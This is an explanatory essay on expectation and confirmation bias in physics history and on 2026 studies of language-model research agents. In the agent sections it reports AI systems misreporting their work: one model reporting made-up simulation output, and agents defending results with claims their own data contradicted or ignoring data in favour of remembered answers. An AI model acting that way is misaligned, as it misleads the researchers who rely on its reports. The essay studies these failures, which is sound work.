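An experiment that relies on a theory can still produce evidence against it. Albert Michelson assumed that light travels through an invisible "aether" and built an instrument to measure the Earth's speed through it. He found no effect, and his result became evidence against the aether. His procedure could produce an unwelcome result, and he reported it.

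### Testing a theory or exploring without one

Karl Popper argued that scientists should let theory guide their observations. He liked to tell students to "observe", and they would ask him what to observe. Nobody can observe everything, so he thought scientists should pick the observations most likely to refute their theory, because anyone who looks for confirmations can find them. Psychologists have studied whether people try to refute their own hypotheses, most famously with Peter Wason's rule-discovery task. On Popper's view, the parabola agent was right to use its hypothesis but wrong to test only its safest predictions.

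Popper's advice is less useful when scientists have no theory that makes definite predictions. Friedrich Steinle, Richard Burian and Rose-Mary Sargent independently introduced the term "exploratory experimentation" in the 1990s, according to Beauchemin and Staley. An exploratory experimenter changes one condition after another to see what happens. Steinle's examples include André-Marie Ampère, who in 1820 moved a magnetic needle to many positions around a current-carrying wire and looked for a rule for how the needle turned.

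Exploration still relies on background knowledge. Ampère had to decide that position was worth varying, but he did not need to predict the result before choosing the next position. An agent that measured at every whole number from 0 to 10 would find the second peak at x = 8 with 11 measurements. The same approach is impractical for 95 trillion mixtures, so an agent with many ingredients has to explore a few conditions and use a hypothesis to choose among the rest.

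### Millikan's oil drops

Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge is the best-known case of a scientist choosing which readings to accept. Between October 1911 and April 1912, he timed oil drops as they fell through air and then rose in an electric field. He calculated each drop's total charge from these speeds. Sometimes a drop caught an ion and changed speed, which let him calculate the change in charge separately. If charge comes in equal units, the total and the change should both be whole multiples of the same unit.

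Holton (1998), in *The scientific imagination*, compared Millikan's notebooks with his published paper. For one drop in March 1912, the two estimates of the unit of charge were only about 0.1% apart, and Millikan called it a beauty. For the next drop they were about 1% apart, and he wrote that he would not use it. The published paper used 58 of about 140 drops but falsely stated that these were all the drops he had studied over 60 consecutive days.

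Millikan's rival in Vienna, Felix Ehrenhaft, believed that charges smaller than the electron's existed. Holton shows how Ehrenhaft could have read the rejected drop. Millikan had assumed total charges of 11, 13 and 14 units. If they were 10.9, 12.9 and 13.9 units, the two estimates would agree almost exactly, which would suggest that charge comes in tenths of Millikan's unit. This is weak evidence, though, because tenths would fit nearly any measurement. A total of about 11 units is always within 0.05 units of the nearest tenth, an error of under 0.5%.

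Historians disagree about why Millikan rejected drops. David Goodstein of Caltech, quoted by the American Physical Society (APS), argues that Millikan left out drops with incomplete observations, not ones with the wrong charge. That may be true of most of them, but the physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin found a drop from 16 April 1912 that Millikan had marked "Publish". After calculating an unusual charge from it, Millikan wrote "Won't work" and never explained the omission in print.

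Franklin also recalculated the charge from Millikan's original data, as SHiPS Resource Center's *Flirting with Fraud* describes. He found that including the rejected drops hardly changed the value but increased the statistical error. So Millikan's selection made the result look more precise than it was. The recalculation doesn't justify the selection, because Millikan hadn't done that calculation and couldn't have known that leaving out drops would hardly affect the value.

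Accepting every reading could also mislead. Ehrenhaft published 1,000 measurements of fog droplets, apparently without rejecting any, and saw no sign of a fixed unit of charge. Holton thinks Millikan needed a "suspension of disbelief", putting off judging apparent refutations while a hypothesis was still new. But Millikan also spent ten years testing Einstein's equation for the photoelectric effect, which he thought was wrong, and confirmed it.

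The dispute with Ehrenhaft lasted many years, and no laboratory directly disproved his claims. Physicists sided with Millikan partly because his unit of charge agreed with other results, such as Ernest Rutherford's measurement of the charge on alpha particles.

A separate error in Millikan's value lasted about two decades. The American Institute of Physics puts it at 0.5% and traces most of it to the wrong value he had adopted for the viscosity of air. Millikan (1930), in *The most probable 1930 values of the electron and related constants*, still gave (4.770 ± 0.005) × 10⁻¹⁰ in the electrostatic units of the time. The modern value is 4.803, which differs from his by more than six times his stated uncertainty. X-ray measurements, which did not depend on the viscosity of air, had displaced the oil-drop value by about 1935. The wrong viscosity value, which went into every calculation, therefore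 did more damage to the result than the data selection that historians have criticised.

### Measurements that agreed on the wrong speed of light

Scientists can also bias a result by looking harder for errors when they dislike the answer. Between 1935 and 1941, several groups measured the speed of light and got values that agreed with each other but were about 17 kilometres per second too low. Isaac, in *Escape from Zanzibar*, gives these figures:

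| Measurement | Method | Speed (km/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Michelson, Pease and Pearson, 1935 | Rotating mirror | 299,774 ± 6 |
| Anderson, 1937 | Electronically timed light | 299,771 ± 15 |
| Hüttel, 1940 | Electronically timed light | 299,771 ± 10 |
| Anderson, 1941 | Electronically timed light | 299,776 ± 14 |
| Essen, 1947 | Radio waves in a metal cylinder | 299,793 ± 9 |
| Aslakson, 1949 | Radar | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 |
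| Bergstrand, 1950 | Timed light over a longer distance | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 |

The modern value for the speed of light is 299,792.458 km/s. Most of the early results were not badly wrong individually. Anderson's 1941 value, for example, differs from the modern one by only 1.2 times its stated uncertainty. But all of them were too low, so combining them made the answer look more certain without making it more accurate. The physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the evidence in 1942 and recommended 299,776 ± 4 km/s, which is off by four times the stated uncertainty.

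Birge later noted that eight results, by six investigators using four methods, had agreed about twice as closely as their stated errors implied. He suggested that an investigator looks for faults in the equipment until the result is close to the accepted value, and then stops.

In an invented example, the true value is 100, the accepted value is 90, and an instrument has two faults that each lower its reading by 10. It first reads 80. The experimenter finds one fault, gets 90 and publishes. If the accepted value had been 100, the experimenter would have kept looking and found the other fault. Each correction is genuine, and the bias comes entirely from the decision to stop once the reading matches the accepted value.

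Birge had contributed to the problem himself. He had already recommended 299,776 ± 4 in 1934. He also got the uncertainty of 6 for the rotating-mirror result by separating "good" observations from "bad" ones. If he had used the spread of all the observations, the uncertainty would have been about 13, and the modern value would have been well within two standard deviations.

Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff examined the history of measurements of physical constants in 1986 and concluded that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors. *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes their graph of the speed of light, in which the reported values jump twice. *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024) adds that reported values tended to agree with other recent ones, even when later measurements contradicted the whole group. Measured values of a number that describes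 a small asymmetry between matter and antimatter shifted in a similar way. Isaac cites a gap of eight standard deviations between the values from before and after 1973.

Drift alone does not prove that expectations caused the errors. *The physicists philosophy of physics* attributes changes in the measured Hubble constant, the universe's expansion rate, largely to the discovery of systematic errors, with some inevitable peer pressure. Experimenters may also share a faulty input, as they would if they all used Millikan's value for the viscosity of air. *A Problem with the Clustering of Recent Measures of the Distance* (2007) describes how the two causes can combine. Astronomers measuring the distance to a nearby galaxy can choose among many published inputs, corrections and cuts to the data, so they can easily and unintentionally pick ones that lead to the popular answer.

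Measurements with new instruments corrected the accepted speed of light 12 to 15 years after the 1935 result. Some of the evidence came from engineers who were using radar for other purposes. During the Second World War, the British used radar to guide bombers and found that the official speed of light gave systematically wrong distances. Carl Aslakson found a similar discrepancy when he used an American radar system for surveying. He checked his equipment and calculations for errors before he doubted the accepted value, and only as a last resort used the known distances to calculate the speed of light.

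### N-rays and Wood's visit

In early 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. He detected the rays by watching for slight changes in the brightness of a spark or a glowing strip in a dark room. Hines's *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?* reports that at least 30 papers confirmed them within a year. But many skilled physicists elsewhere could not find them.

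One of the sceptics, Robert Wood of Johns Hopkins University, visited Blondlot's laboratory in September 1904. His letter to *Nature*, which Hines reprints, describes his checks. He asked the experimenters to tell him when his hand was blocking the rays, and they never got it right. In three attempts, they also failed to tell which way round he had placed the prism that supposedly spread the rays into a spectrum. That result is weak by itself, since someone guessing would have a one in eight chance of failing all three times. But when Wood secretly removed the prism, they continued to find the spectrum in the same places. When he replaced a steel file that supposedly gave off the rays with a piece of wood, an observer still saw the effect.

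The experimenters had an excuse for each of the early failures. They said Wood could see no change because his eyes were not sensitive enough, and they blamed the mistakes with the prism on fatigue. They could always find an excuse because, as Duhem argued, any failed test also depends on assumptions about the equipment and the observer. Removing the prism left less room for excuses, because their own theory implied that the pattern should disappear.

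Blondlot also had photographs in which the spark looked brighter with the rays than without them. But the experimenter made the exposures by hand in five-second turns and knew which ones included the rays, so he could have held one position slightly longer without noticing. The spark's brightness also varied by about 25%. Wood proposed taking a dozen or more photographs through two sealed screens, only one of which would block the rays, without letting the person exposing the plates know which screen was in place.

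Scientists took N-rays seriously for about a year and a half. Researchers at rival laboratories raised doubts, and Wood settled them by visiting Blondlot's laboratory and controlling the equipment himself. In the years after Wood's letter, the French Academy received only one more confirming report, though Blondlot continued his search.

James Chadwick later used the same approach in a dispute about whether certain elements give off particles under bombardment. Hans Pettersson's assistants in Vienna counted faint flashes on a screen, but Rutherford's team in Cambridge saw none from the same elements. While the assistants watched the screen, Chadwick secretly switched between the normal setup and one in which no particles could reach it. They reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both setups.

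### The ozone readings that a computer flagged

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported from ground-based measurements that spring ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen sharply since the 1970s. NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been measuring ozone over the whole region since 1978, so people asked why NASA had not announced the loss first. A popular answer is that NASA's software had automatically discarded the low readings because nobody believed ozone could fall so far.

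The software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of the ozone in a column of air, as suspect but did not delete them. Earlier measurements had suggested that such low values were errors. Pawan Bhartia and Richard McPeters, who worked on the satellite data, have said that in 1984 they noticed a steep rise in flagged readings for October 1983, concentrated over Antarctica.

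The NASA team compared the satellite readings with those from a ground station at the South Pole, which reported a normal level of about 300 units. The station's readings later turned out to be wrong, but at the time they were a good reason to doubt the satellite. The team kept checking and submitted a summary for a conference in August 1985, by which time the British paper had appeared. NASA's full paper followed in 1986.

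The error flag probably delayed recognition, because people pay less attention to flagged readings. But a simple count of flags revealed the problem within about a year of the measurements. Because NASA had kept the readings, its scientists could also map how the ozone loss had spread since the satellite's launch, which the Halley Bay instrument could not do. If the software had deleted low readings, as in the popular story, the mistake would have taken much longer to correct.

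The case also shows that readings from an independent instrument can be wrong. The British measurements were correct and the South Pole readings were not, although both were taken from the ground. A research agent that receives two conflicting readings needs to know how each instrument was operating, and needs a record of which instruments disagreed.

### Collider triggers

The closest precedent for agents that select their own data is probably the trigger system of a particle collider. At the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), bunches of protons cross about 40 million times a second inside each of the two largest detectors, ATLAS and CMS. Neither can store that much data. Fast electronics take a few millionths of a second to filter the crossings, reducing the rate to about 100,000 a second. A large group of computers then reduces it to a few thousand a second or less. In total, the trigger system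 permanently discards the data from about 99.99% of crossings.

Physicists list the rules in a "trigger menu". One rule might keep any crossing that produces an electron above a certain energy, and another might require several energetic jets of particles. Physicists choose the rules partly on the basis of theory, favoring signals they expect from the Higgs boson or from proposed new particles. Many triggers also assume that interesting particles appear where the protons collide. Such a trigger could miss an unknown particle that travels some distance before it decays, so both experiments have added triggers for this case.

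This selection is necessary because an experiment that kept crossings at random could not have found the Higgs boson at any practical recording rate. If it kept ten crossings a second for ten million seconds, roughly a year of running, and each crossing had about 50 collisions, it would record five billion collisions. Only about one collision in a billion makes a Higgs boson, so the sample would contain about five, hidden among ordinary collisions.

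Physicists do keep small random samples, called "zero-bias" data, to see what the detector records when no theory picks the crossings. They also keep "minimum-bias" samples, which require only a little activity in the detector. Of the common events that pass a loose test, they may keep one in every thousand and give it a weight of 1,000. This is inverse-probability weighting again, with selection rates that the physicists set themselves. Together, these samples let physicists measure how often a stricter trigger misses events it should keep. They serve as audit samples for ordinary collisions, but they cannot reveal a rare process that the trigger menu rejects.

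CMS has tried to cover part of that gap with anomaly detection. Since 2024 it has used a neural network called AXOL1TL, which learned from zero-bias data what ordinary crossings look like and keeps some of the unusual ones. This doesn't require a theory of the new particle, but the network receives only a summary of each crossing, including the energies and directions of the main particles and jets, so it cannot detect anything the summary leaves out.

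Nobody has shown that the LHC's triggers discarded a discovery, but this is only limited reassurance because the evidence would be in the discarded data. If physicists found such an error, they would have to change the trigger menu and wait for new collisions. A chemistry agent could go back and test the samples it had skipped, provided they had been kept.

### Why physicists began to hide their own results

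Blind analysis is a way to prevent the kind of stopping that Birge described. Researchers hide the result from themselves until they have settled how to analyse the data. In one common method, a computer adds a secret number to the measured quantity. In the invented example, a secret offset of 37 would make the first reading 117 and the next one 127. The experimenter could not tell that 127 corresponds to the accepted value of 90, so would have no reason to stop there.

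Frank Dunnington used an early version of blind analysis in the 1930s to measure the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The answer depended on an angle in the apparatus. He asked the machinist to make the angle close to 340 degrees but not to tell him its exact size, and measured it only after finishing the rest of the analysis. Particle physicists began to use blind analysis widely in the 1990s, as experience with false signals and drifting measurements of constants made them worry about tuning their methods to get an expected answer. When they search for a rare particle, they often hide the part of the data where it should appear and use the rest to choose their rules for selecting events.

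A related method tests whether researchers can recognise a signal. In September 2010 a few people secretly added a false gravitational wave to the data from the two American LIGO detectors and their partner, Virgo. The other scientists found it, analysed it and prepared a paper before learning six months later that it was false. Wood's test with the prism was similar, but he removed the cause of a supposed signal instead of adding a false one.

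Blinding would have stopped Millikan from rejecting a drop because of its charge, but his value for the viscosity of air would still have been wrong. Blinding also makes some mistakes harder to notice, because it hides absurd results that could have alerted the researcher.

An agent in a closed loop has to see its results, but a secret offset can still work in some cases. Adding the same number to every yield does not change which mixture is best, so the agent could continue its search without knowing whether it had matched a published record. This would fail if the agent could infer the offset, for example from a control sample with a known yield.

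### Correctives that agents may lack

Rival laboratories helped to end belief in N-rays because their members had different training and no stake in Blondlot's claim. If the agents in 100 laboratories all use the same language model, they may make similar choices about which readings to trust and which explanations to consider. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose each agent's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ. The variance of the average of n agents is

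σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the correlation between the agents' errors is ρ = 0.5, the average of 100 agents is only about as accurate as the average of two independent ones. If ρ = 0.1, it is about as accurate as the average of nine. These correlations are hypothetical, and the real ones would depend on the task. Using different models may not be enough to make their errors independent, because separate teams measuring the speed of light with different methods still agreed on a wrong value that they all knew from the literature.

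Agents that share a model can still use different instruments, which is how most of the error in the electron's charge and the speed of light was corrected. But an agent that considers a question settled has little reason to spend part of its budget on measuring the same quantity another way, and copies of it will probably agree. Laboratories that buy the same robots and calibration software would also share any faults in them. The wartime engineers had a reason to find the error because their distances came out wrong, and agents whose results have to work in practice may get a similar warning.

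Retaining data is the easiest of these correctives to keep when an agent does the research. Millikan's notebooks let historians check his selection of data decades later, and NASA could return to readings that its software had flagged. An agent can log every reading, including those it rejects, along with the reason it gave at the time. People or a different model could then reanalyse the log. But they could not recover a measurement that the agent never made, and copies of the same model would tend to leave out the same measurements.

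Some checks work without a rival or a second instrument. Physicists who use general relativity to extract a gravitational wave from noisy data risk assuming the theory they want to test. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, they subtract the predicted wave from the data and check whether what remains looks like noise. They also fit the low-frequency and high-frequency parts of the signal separately and see whether the results match. An agent could run similar checks on its own data.

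## Experiments on language-model agents: choosing tests and revising beliefs

A language model can check a dataset for signs of error when asked, but an agent may not look for evidence against its own hypothesis unprompted. Researchers can study whether it does by giving agents problems with known answers and recording every test they run. Most of these experiments date from 2026. In some, agents updated their beliefs almost perfectly, and in others they ignored much of the evidence they had collected.

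### Wason's rule-discovery task

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, and asked them to discover the rule by proposing other triples. He told them whether each one fitted. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. People tended to guess something narrower, such as even numbers going up by two, and to test it with triples like 8, 10, 12. Those triples fitted the real rule too, so testing them could not show that the guess was wrong.

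*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises his results. Six people named the rule at their first attempt, and 21 named it eventually. Those who were right first time had run an average of 1.79 disconfirming tests for every test they expected to succeed. The others had run 0.24, or about one disconfirming test for every four they expected to succeed.

Psychologists long treated the preference for expected successes as irrational. In 1987 Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha showed that this was too simple, because a test that someone expects to succeed can still fail. Suppose the guess is "any increasing numbers" and the true rule is "even numbers going up by two". The triple 1, 2, 3 should then get a yes but gets a no, which refutes the guess. A disconfirming test such as 6, 4, 2 gets a no under both rules and teaches nothing. Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026),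 in *FALSIFYBENCH*, set out the possibilities, the main ones being:

| The guess is | A test expected to succeed | A disconfirming test |
|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | Can never refute it | Can refute it |
| Too broad | Can refute it | Can never refute it |
| Partly overlapping with the rule | Can refute it | Can refute it |

The parabola agent's guess, that only settings near 3 give a high y, was too narrow in the same way.

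### Language models playing the game

Jhaveri and colleagues gave a version of Wason's task to eight language models. They ran three of them both with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, for a total of eleven settings. Each game started with a triple of numbers that fitted four rules, one of which was the hidden rule. For example, −77, 75, −47 are all odd, have the largest number in the middle, mix positive and negative numbers, and include a multiple of three. On each of 45 turns, the model stated its current guess at the rule, proposed a triple, and was told whether that triple fitted the hidden rule.

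In all eleven settings, the models favoured tests that they expected to succeed, choosing between 0.14 and 0.72 disconfirming tests for each one. Success ranged from 6% of games for the smallest model without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached 78% with extra instructions. This scoring is generous, because a game counted as a success if any of the model's 45 guesses was right, even if the model later abandoned that guess.

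The two extra instructions came from research on people. The first was to pick a feature of the previous triple and try a triple with the opposite feature. The second was to find two rules, one for triples that fit and one for triples that don't. Across the six settings with reasoning, average success rose from 42% to 56%. Without reasoning, the first instruction raised the average from 19% to 25%, and the second lowered it to 13%.

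Both instructions usually led to more disconfirming tests as well. It is unclear whether these tests caused the improvement, because switching on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success from 33% to 41% while its ratio of disconfirming tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The two smaller Qwen3 models showed the same pattern. Perhaps reasoning helped the models learn more from each answer or think of better rules. Jhaveri and colleagues did not track whether each guess was too narrow or too broad, so some of the tests they counted as biased may have been good choices.

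Bertolazzi and colleagues designed a game in which the first guess is usually too narrow. The player sees three items, such as a bat, a seabird and a tarsier, and has to find the general category, here "animals". Among 12 models, those that ran more disconfirming tests generally solved more games. GPT-5.2-Chat solved the most games, 75 out of 100, while the best model without reasoning solved 41. Several of the stronger reasoning models ran far more disconfirming tests than the models without reasoning, but because the comparison is between different models, something other than reasoning may explain the difference.

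Good tests were not enough either. In 23 of the 25 games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it had considered at least one rule about spelling, such as that all the words start with the same letter. A disconfirming test can eliminate a rule like this, but the model still has to think of a better one.

### Searching with a wrong hypothesis

Research agents also choose what to read. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested newer models on this in November. They wrote small collections of documents about fictional people and asked the agents questions such as who wrote a certain book of tables. In some trials the user added a wrong answer, said they were unsure, and asked the agent to check. The agent could search or open a document up to eight times.

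The user's wrong suggestion lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol by 42 percentage points but had no detectable effect on Claude Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. According to the logs, GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in its searches. The share of trials in which they turned up evidence against the wrong answer fell by 41 percentage points with the suggestion. When the model did open such evidence, in 66 trials, it never gave the user's answer. MiniMax M2.5, by contrast, opened such evidence in 135 trials and still gave the user's answer in about 45% of them.

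Telling the agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis had mixed results. It helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been failing to find such evidence. GLM-5 became 30 points more accurate, although it opened hardly any more of this evidence than before. MiniMax M2.5 opened more of it but became 10.5 points less accurate.

Some of the effect on GPT-5.6 Sol may come from the search tool, which matched keywords, so an agent that typed in the suggested name got documents containing that name. The agents may also have been deferring to the user. When they stated their own hypothesis before searching, which is closer to a research agent's situation, the effects were smaller and less consistent.

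An agent's earlier steps can also narrow its search. Xiao and Yu started some agents with a record of ten steps along a dead end, and others with ten neutral steps of equal length. Claude Opus 5 was 15 percentage points less likely to switch to a productive line of search after the dead end than after the neutral steps, and Qwen3-Next was 63.5 points less likely.

In another test, placing a document with the wrong answer first in the search results made most models more likely to adopt that answer. The order hardly mattered when agents received all the evidence. Xiao and Yu suggest that agents are more sensitive to order when they have to search, but the two groups also saw different evidence. The searching agents had only three actions, enough for one search and two documents, and the first page offered one document for each answer. The agents with full evidence could see more documents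 for the right answer than for the wrong one. The order may have mattered mainly because it broke a tie between the two answers.

### Updating when the probabilities are known

An agent that has found evidence still needs to change its beliefs by the right amount. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested whether language models do this, using invented worlds that contained eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. They gave each model the prior probability of every class and the rules that determined the probability of each result, so a program could calculate the correct posterior and compare it with the model's answer.

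The models were far from the correct posterior after a few experiments when they answered without reasoning, but recent open models that used reasoning computed it almost exactly, apart from arithmetic errors. One of them, Gemma-4-31B, chose its own experiments and identified the protein as reliably as a Bayesian program. In a harder version, the posterior had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified simulation as the method it needed but had no way to run one, and it reported made-up output. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian program.

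These results make it unlikely that modern agents reach bad conclusions because they cannot apply Bayes' rule. They don't show that an agent can recover from a misspecified model, because the true protein was always among the eight classes and the stated probabilities were correct. The straight-line agent also updated perfectly, but became increasingly certain of the wrong slope.

Agents have done fairly well in other tests of how they choose experiments. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro identified hidden mechanisms more often than two standard methods, one that spread experiments evenly and one that used Bayesian optimisation. It did worse than a program that simulated the candidate experiments and chose by expected information gain. Bayesian optimisation is usually used to find the best result, not the best explanation, so it may be easy to beat here. *MineralExp* (2026) asked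 agents which of 19 kinds of experiment would test a hypothesis about a mineral deposit. The agents, including one that used GPT-6.1 Sol, found most of the necessary experiments but added many unnecessary ones. Unnecessary experiments waste money, but choosing them is a different fault from looking only for confirmation.

### Evidence that agents collect and ignore

In most research, nobody supplies the hypotheses or their probabilities. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied more than 25,000 agent runs in eight domains, with tasks ranging from setting up molecular simulations to working out a molecule's structure from its spectra. They paired three models with two scaffolds (the software that prompts a model, runs its tools and returns the results). Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled the steps in each run's log,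 or trace, as hypotheses, tests, evidence, updates and so on, and marked which steps depended on which.

In 68% of traces, the agent obtained a result but did not use it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. It revised a belief in response to contrary evidence in 26% of traces, and used several independent tests to evaluate one hypothesis in 7%.

The 68% figure may overstate the problem, because the rate was highest, at 82%, in tasks where the agent mostly follows a known procedure. Many results in those tasks may only confirm that a step worked, and ignoring them does little harm. The 60% rate in tasks that require testing hypotheses is more worrying. The 26% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the evidence justified a revision, since an agent whose first hypothesis is right has no need to revise it.

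One of the three models under test also did the labelling, and it could label only the reasoning that an agent had written down. The other two were GPT-4o and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. All three were more than a year old by December 2026, so the percentages probably don't describe current agents well.

Ríos-García and colleagues also estimated what determined success. The language model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance that their statistical model could explain, and the scaffold for 1.5%. They conclude that better scaffolds alone cannot fix the problem. They support this with an experiment in which they gave agents the opening steps of earlier successful runs. One or two steps helped with some procedural tasks, but in harder domains the agents improved only when given nearly the whole solution.

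However, both of their scaffolds were general-purpose, so the 1.5% figure is weak evidence about software designed to improve how an agent tests hypotheses. The instructions that Jhaveri and colleagues borrowed from psychology raised success by 14 points. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), planning alone did not lead agents to revise their beliefs explicitly, but a protocol that made them record hypotheses and evidence did.

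### When the agent already knows an answer

An agent can ignore its data and still be right. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested for this in October with 18 questions about gene activity in single cells. For each question they prepared versions of the dataset in which the evidence was intact, missing or reversed, so that it supported a different answer. They then calculated evidence-grounded accuracy, which credits an agent only if it does three things:

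- It answers correctly with the original data.
- It changes its answer, or says that the data are insufficient, when the evidence is missing.
- It gives the new answer when the evidence is reversed.

Agents using three Claude models averaged 95% on ordinary accuracy and 41% on evidence-grounded accuracy. They answered 83% of the questions correctly with no data. In one run, an agent was asked which gene identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels. It chose PECAM1 even though it had noticed that the gene was missing from the dataset.

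Sticking to a known answer can be reasonable. If an agent is 99% sure of a textbook fact and the data favour another answer by 10 to 1, it should still be about 91% sure of that fact. A careful scientist would then suspect an error in the data and say so, but in most of the runs that kept the original answer after a reversal, the agent never mentioned a conflict. The multiple-choice format may also have pushed agents to commit to an answer. When the evidence was missing, agents in 35% of runs said the data could not answer the question, and most of those agents still picked the original answer.

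To find out whether the agents lacked skill or were relying on memory, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with codes in ten of the questions. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, while accuracy with data barely changed. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. So the agents could analyse the data, but they seem to have answered from memory when they recognised the names. A laboratory could hide names when an agent interprets results, although the agent may need them to choose a sensible experiment.

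Stronger models did not have higher evidence-grounded accuracy. Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than the smaller Haiku 4.5 on ordinary accuracy (98% versus 87%) but lower on evidence-grounded accuracy (35% versus 56%). This ranking is uncertain because there were only 18 questions. Part of Haiku's lead also came from cases where it changed its answer without saying that evidence was missing.

### Wrong explanations in a simulated particle detector

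Agents can also misread data even when they have no remembered answer. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, gave coding agents a simulated light detector embedded in ice. The agents had to find out whether photon arrival times could distinguish muons from electrons. Muons produce the sharper early burst. At 10 metres, about 37% of their photons arrived within a nanosecond of the first one, compared with 17% for electrons.

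Five agents, all using Claude Opus 4.6, received this question without further guidance. Three calculated the share of photons that arrived in the first 20–25% of each event's duration. This came to 92% for electrons and 69% for muons, and the agents concluded that electrons had the sharper burst. In fact, electron events contained many more photons, so a few late ones stretched the duration and made the rest look early. At 25 metres the difference disappeared. All three agents already had the data to count photons in a fixed time window, which would have exposed the mistake, but none did.

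Another five agents had to follow a list of steps that included challenging their own conclusions. None defended a claim that its own data contradicted. But four looked only at windows of 5 nanoseconds or longer, which blurred the early burst, and then discarded the measure that would have worked.

Eulig also told five agents, falsely, that electrons have the higher early fraction. All five calculated the fraction and rejected the claim. One then chose a different measure and defended it by claiming a spread of 10–15 nanoseconds, although its own results showed 6.7. Overall, in 4 of 20 episodes with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 with two other models, agents reached results that looked right but defended them with claims that their data contradicted or did not cover. The samples are small and come from a single simulation, so they show that the problem occurs but not how common it is.

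### Committing too early in open-ended research

Agents sometimes give up a hypothesis too easily. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (August 2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 for model use, plus computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

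The two agents handled the engineering well, and their first ideas resembled those of the human researchers. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents began with their most ambitious ideas, rejected them after tests on small or artificial datasets, and ended up with weaker ones. Neither fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours. One reviewer objected that an agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no such signal could work.

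The agents seem to have shown confirmation bias towards the hypothesis that nothing works. They dropped their favourite ideas on thin evidence but held on to this negative conclusion. Reviews by other AI systems raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and the agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats.

Kirgis and colleagues had only five runs, including two pilots, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had nearly all the same failures. *Into the Unknown* (2026) reports similar behaviour in the logs of 64 submissions from nine agents working on open scientific problems. Some agents accepted results despite contradictory evidence, and some recorded a problem without trying to fix it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that raised the correct objection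 to its own conclusion in its report, then dismissed it.

Agents differ in how soon they commit to a set of experiments. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), Claude Opus worked in rounds for its full 12 hours, inspecting results before launching each new round. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, committed within the first hour to a script that ran more than a hundred experiments, and did not analyse any results until the script finished. Codex improved its results less on average, which is consistent with revision along the way being helpful, but the two agents also used different models.

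### Why good updating is not enough

These studies have conflicting results partly because they test different abilities. Filbry and colleagues supplied the hypotheses and the probabilities, so the agents mainly had to calculate what the evidence implied. In Wason's task and the document searches, agents had to decide where to look. Zhang and Li supplied the relevant data, but the data conflicted with answers the agents already knew.

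A model can have one of these abilities without another. GPT-5.6 Sol often failed to find the evidence against a user's wrong answer, but it never repeated the answer after opening that evidence. A wrong suggestion did not noticeably affect Claude Opus 5, but the later Opus 5.5 followed reversed evidence in only 59% of runs.

The remedies differ too. An instruction to run disconfirming tests could help the parabola agent, which never took measurements near the second peak. The instruction would help less if an agent had measured the second peak but dismissed the reading because of what it had read about the reaction, since that agent would already have the result it needs. It might take the reading more seriously if it did not know which reaction it was studying.

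## Case reports from automated laboratories and instruments

The researchers who ran the experiments on language-model agents could count mistakes because they knew the right answers. In a working laboratory, nobody knows the answers in advance, and mistakes usually go unnoticed unless someone rechecks the results. Case reports can therefore show that a failure happens and how, but not how often. The best-known case is Berkeley's A-Lab. Outside chemists examined its data closely because its claims were striking, so its error rate may not be typical of automated laboratories.

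### How the A-Lab chose and read its experiments

The A-Lab makes inorganic powders such as oxides and phosphates. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe a loop with these steps:

1. The researchers chose targets that had not appeared in the laboratory's training data but should be stable according to quantum-mechanical calculations. Most of the information came from the Materials Project, a public database of such calculations.
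2. A model trained on 33,343 published procedures looked for similar known materials and proposed up to five sets of ingredients for each target. Another model proposed a temperature.
3. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours and ground up the product.
4. An X-ray instrument scanned the product, and software worked out which crystals it contained and in what proportions.
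5. If the target made up half of the product or less, an active-learning program proposed new recipes.

The fourth step relies on X-ray diffraction. Each kind of crystal scatters X-rays most strongly at certain angles, producing a pattern of peaks, and a mixture produces overlapping patterns. For each target, the team trained a separate neural network on simulated patterns of known crystals that shared the target's elements, plus the target's own calculated pattern. A second program then used Rietveld refinement, adjusting the dimensions and proportions of the crystals the network predicted until their combined pattern matched the data as closely as possible.

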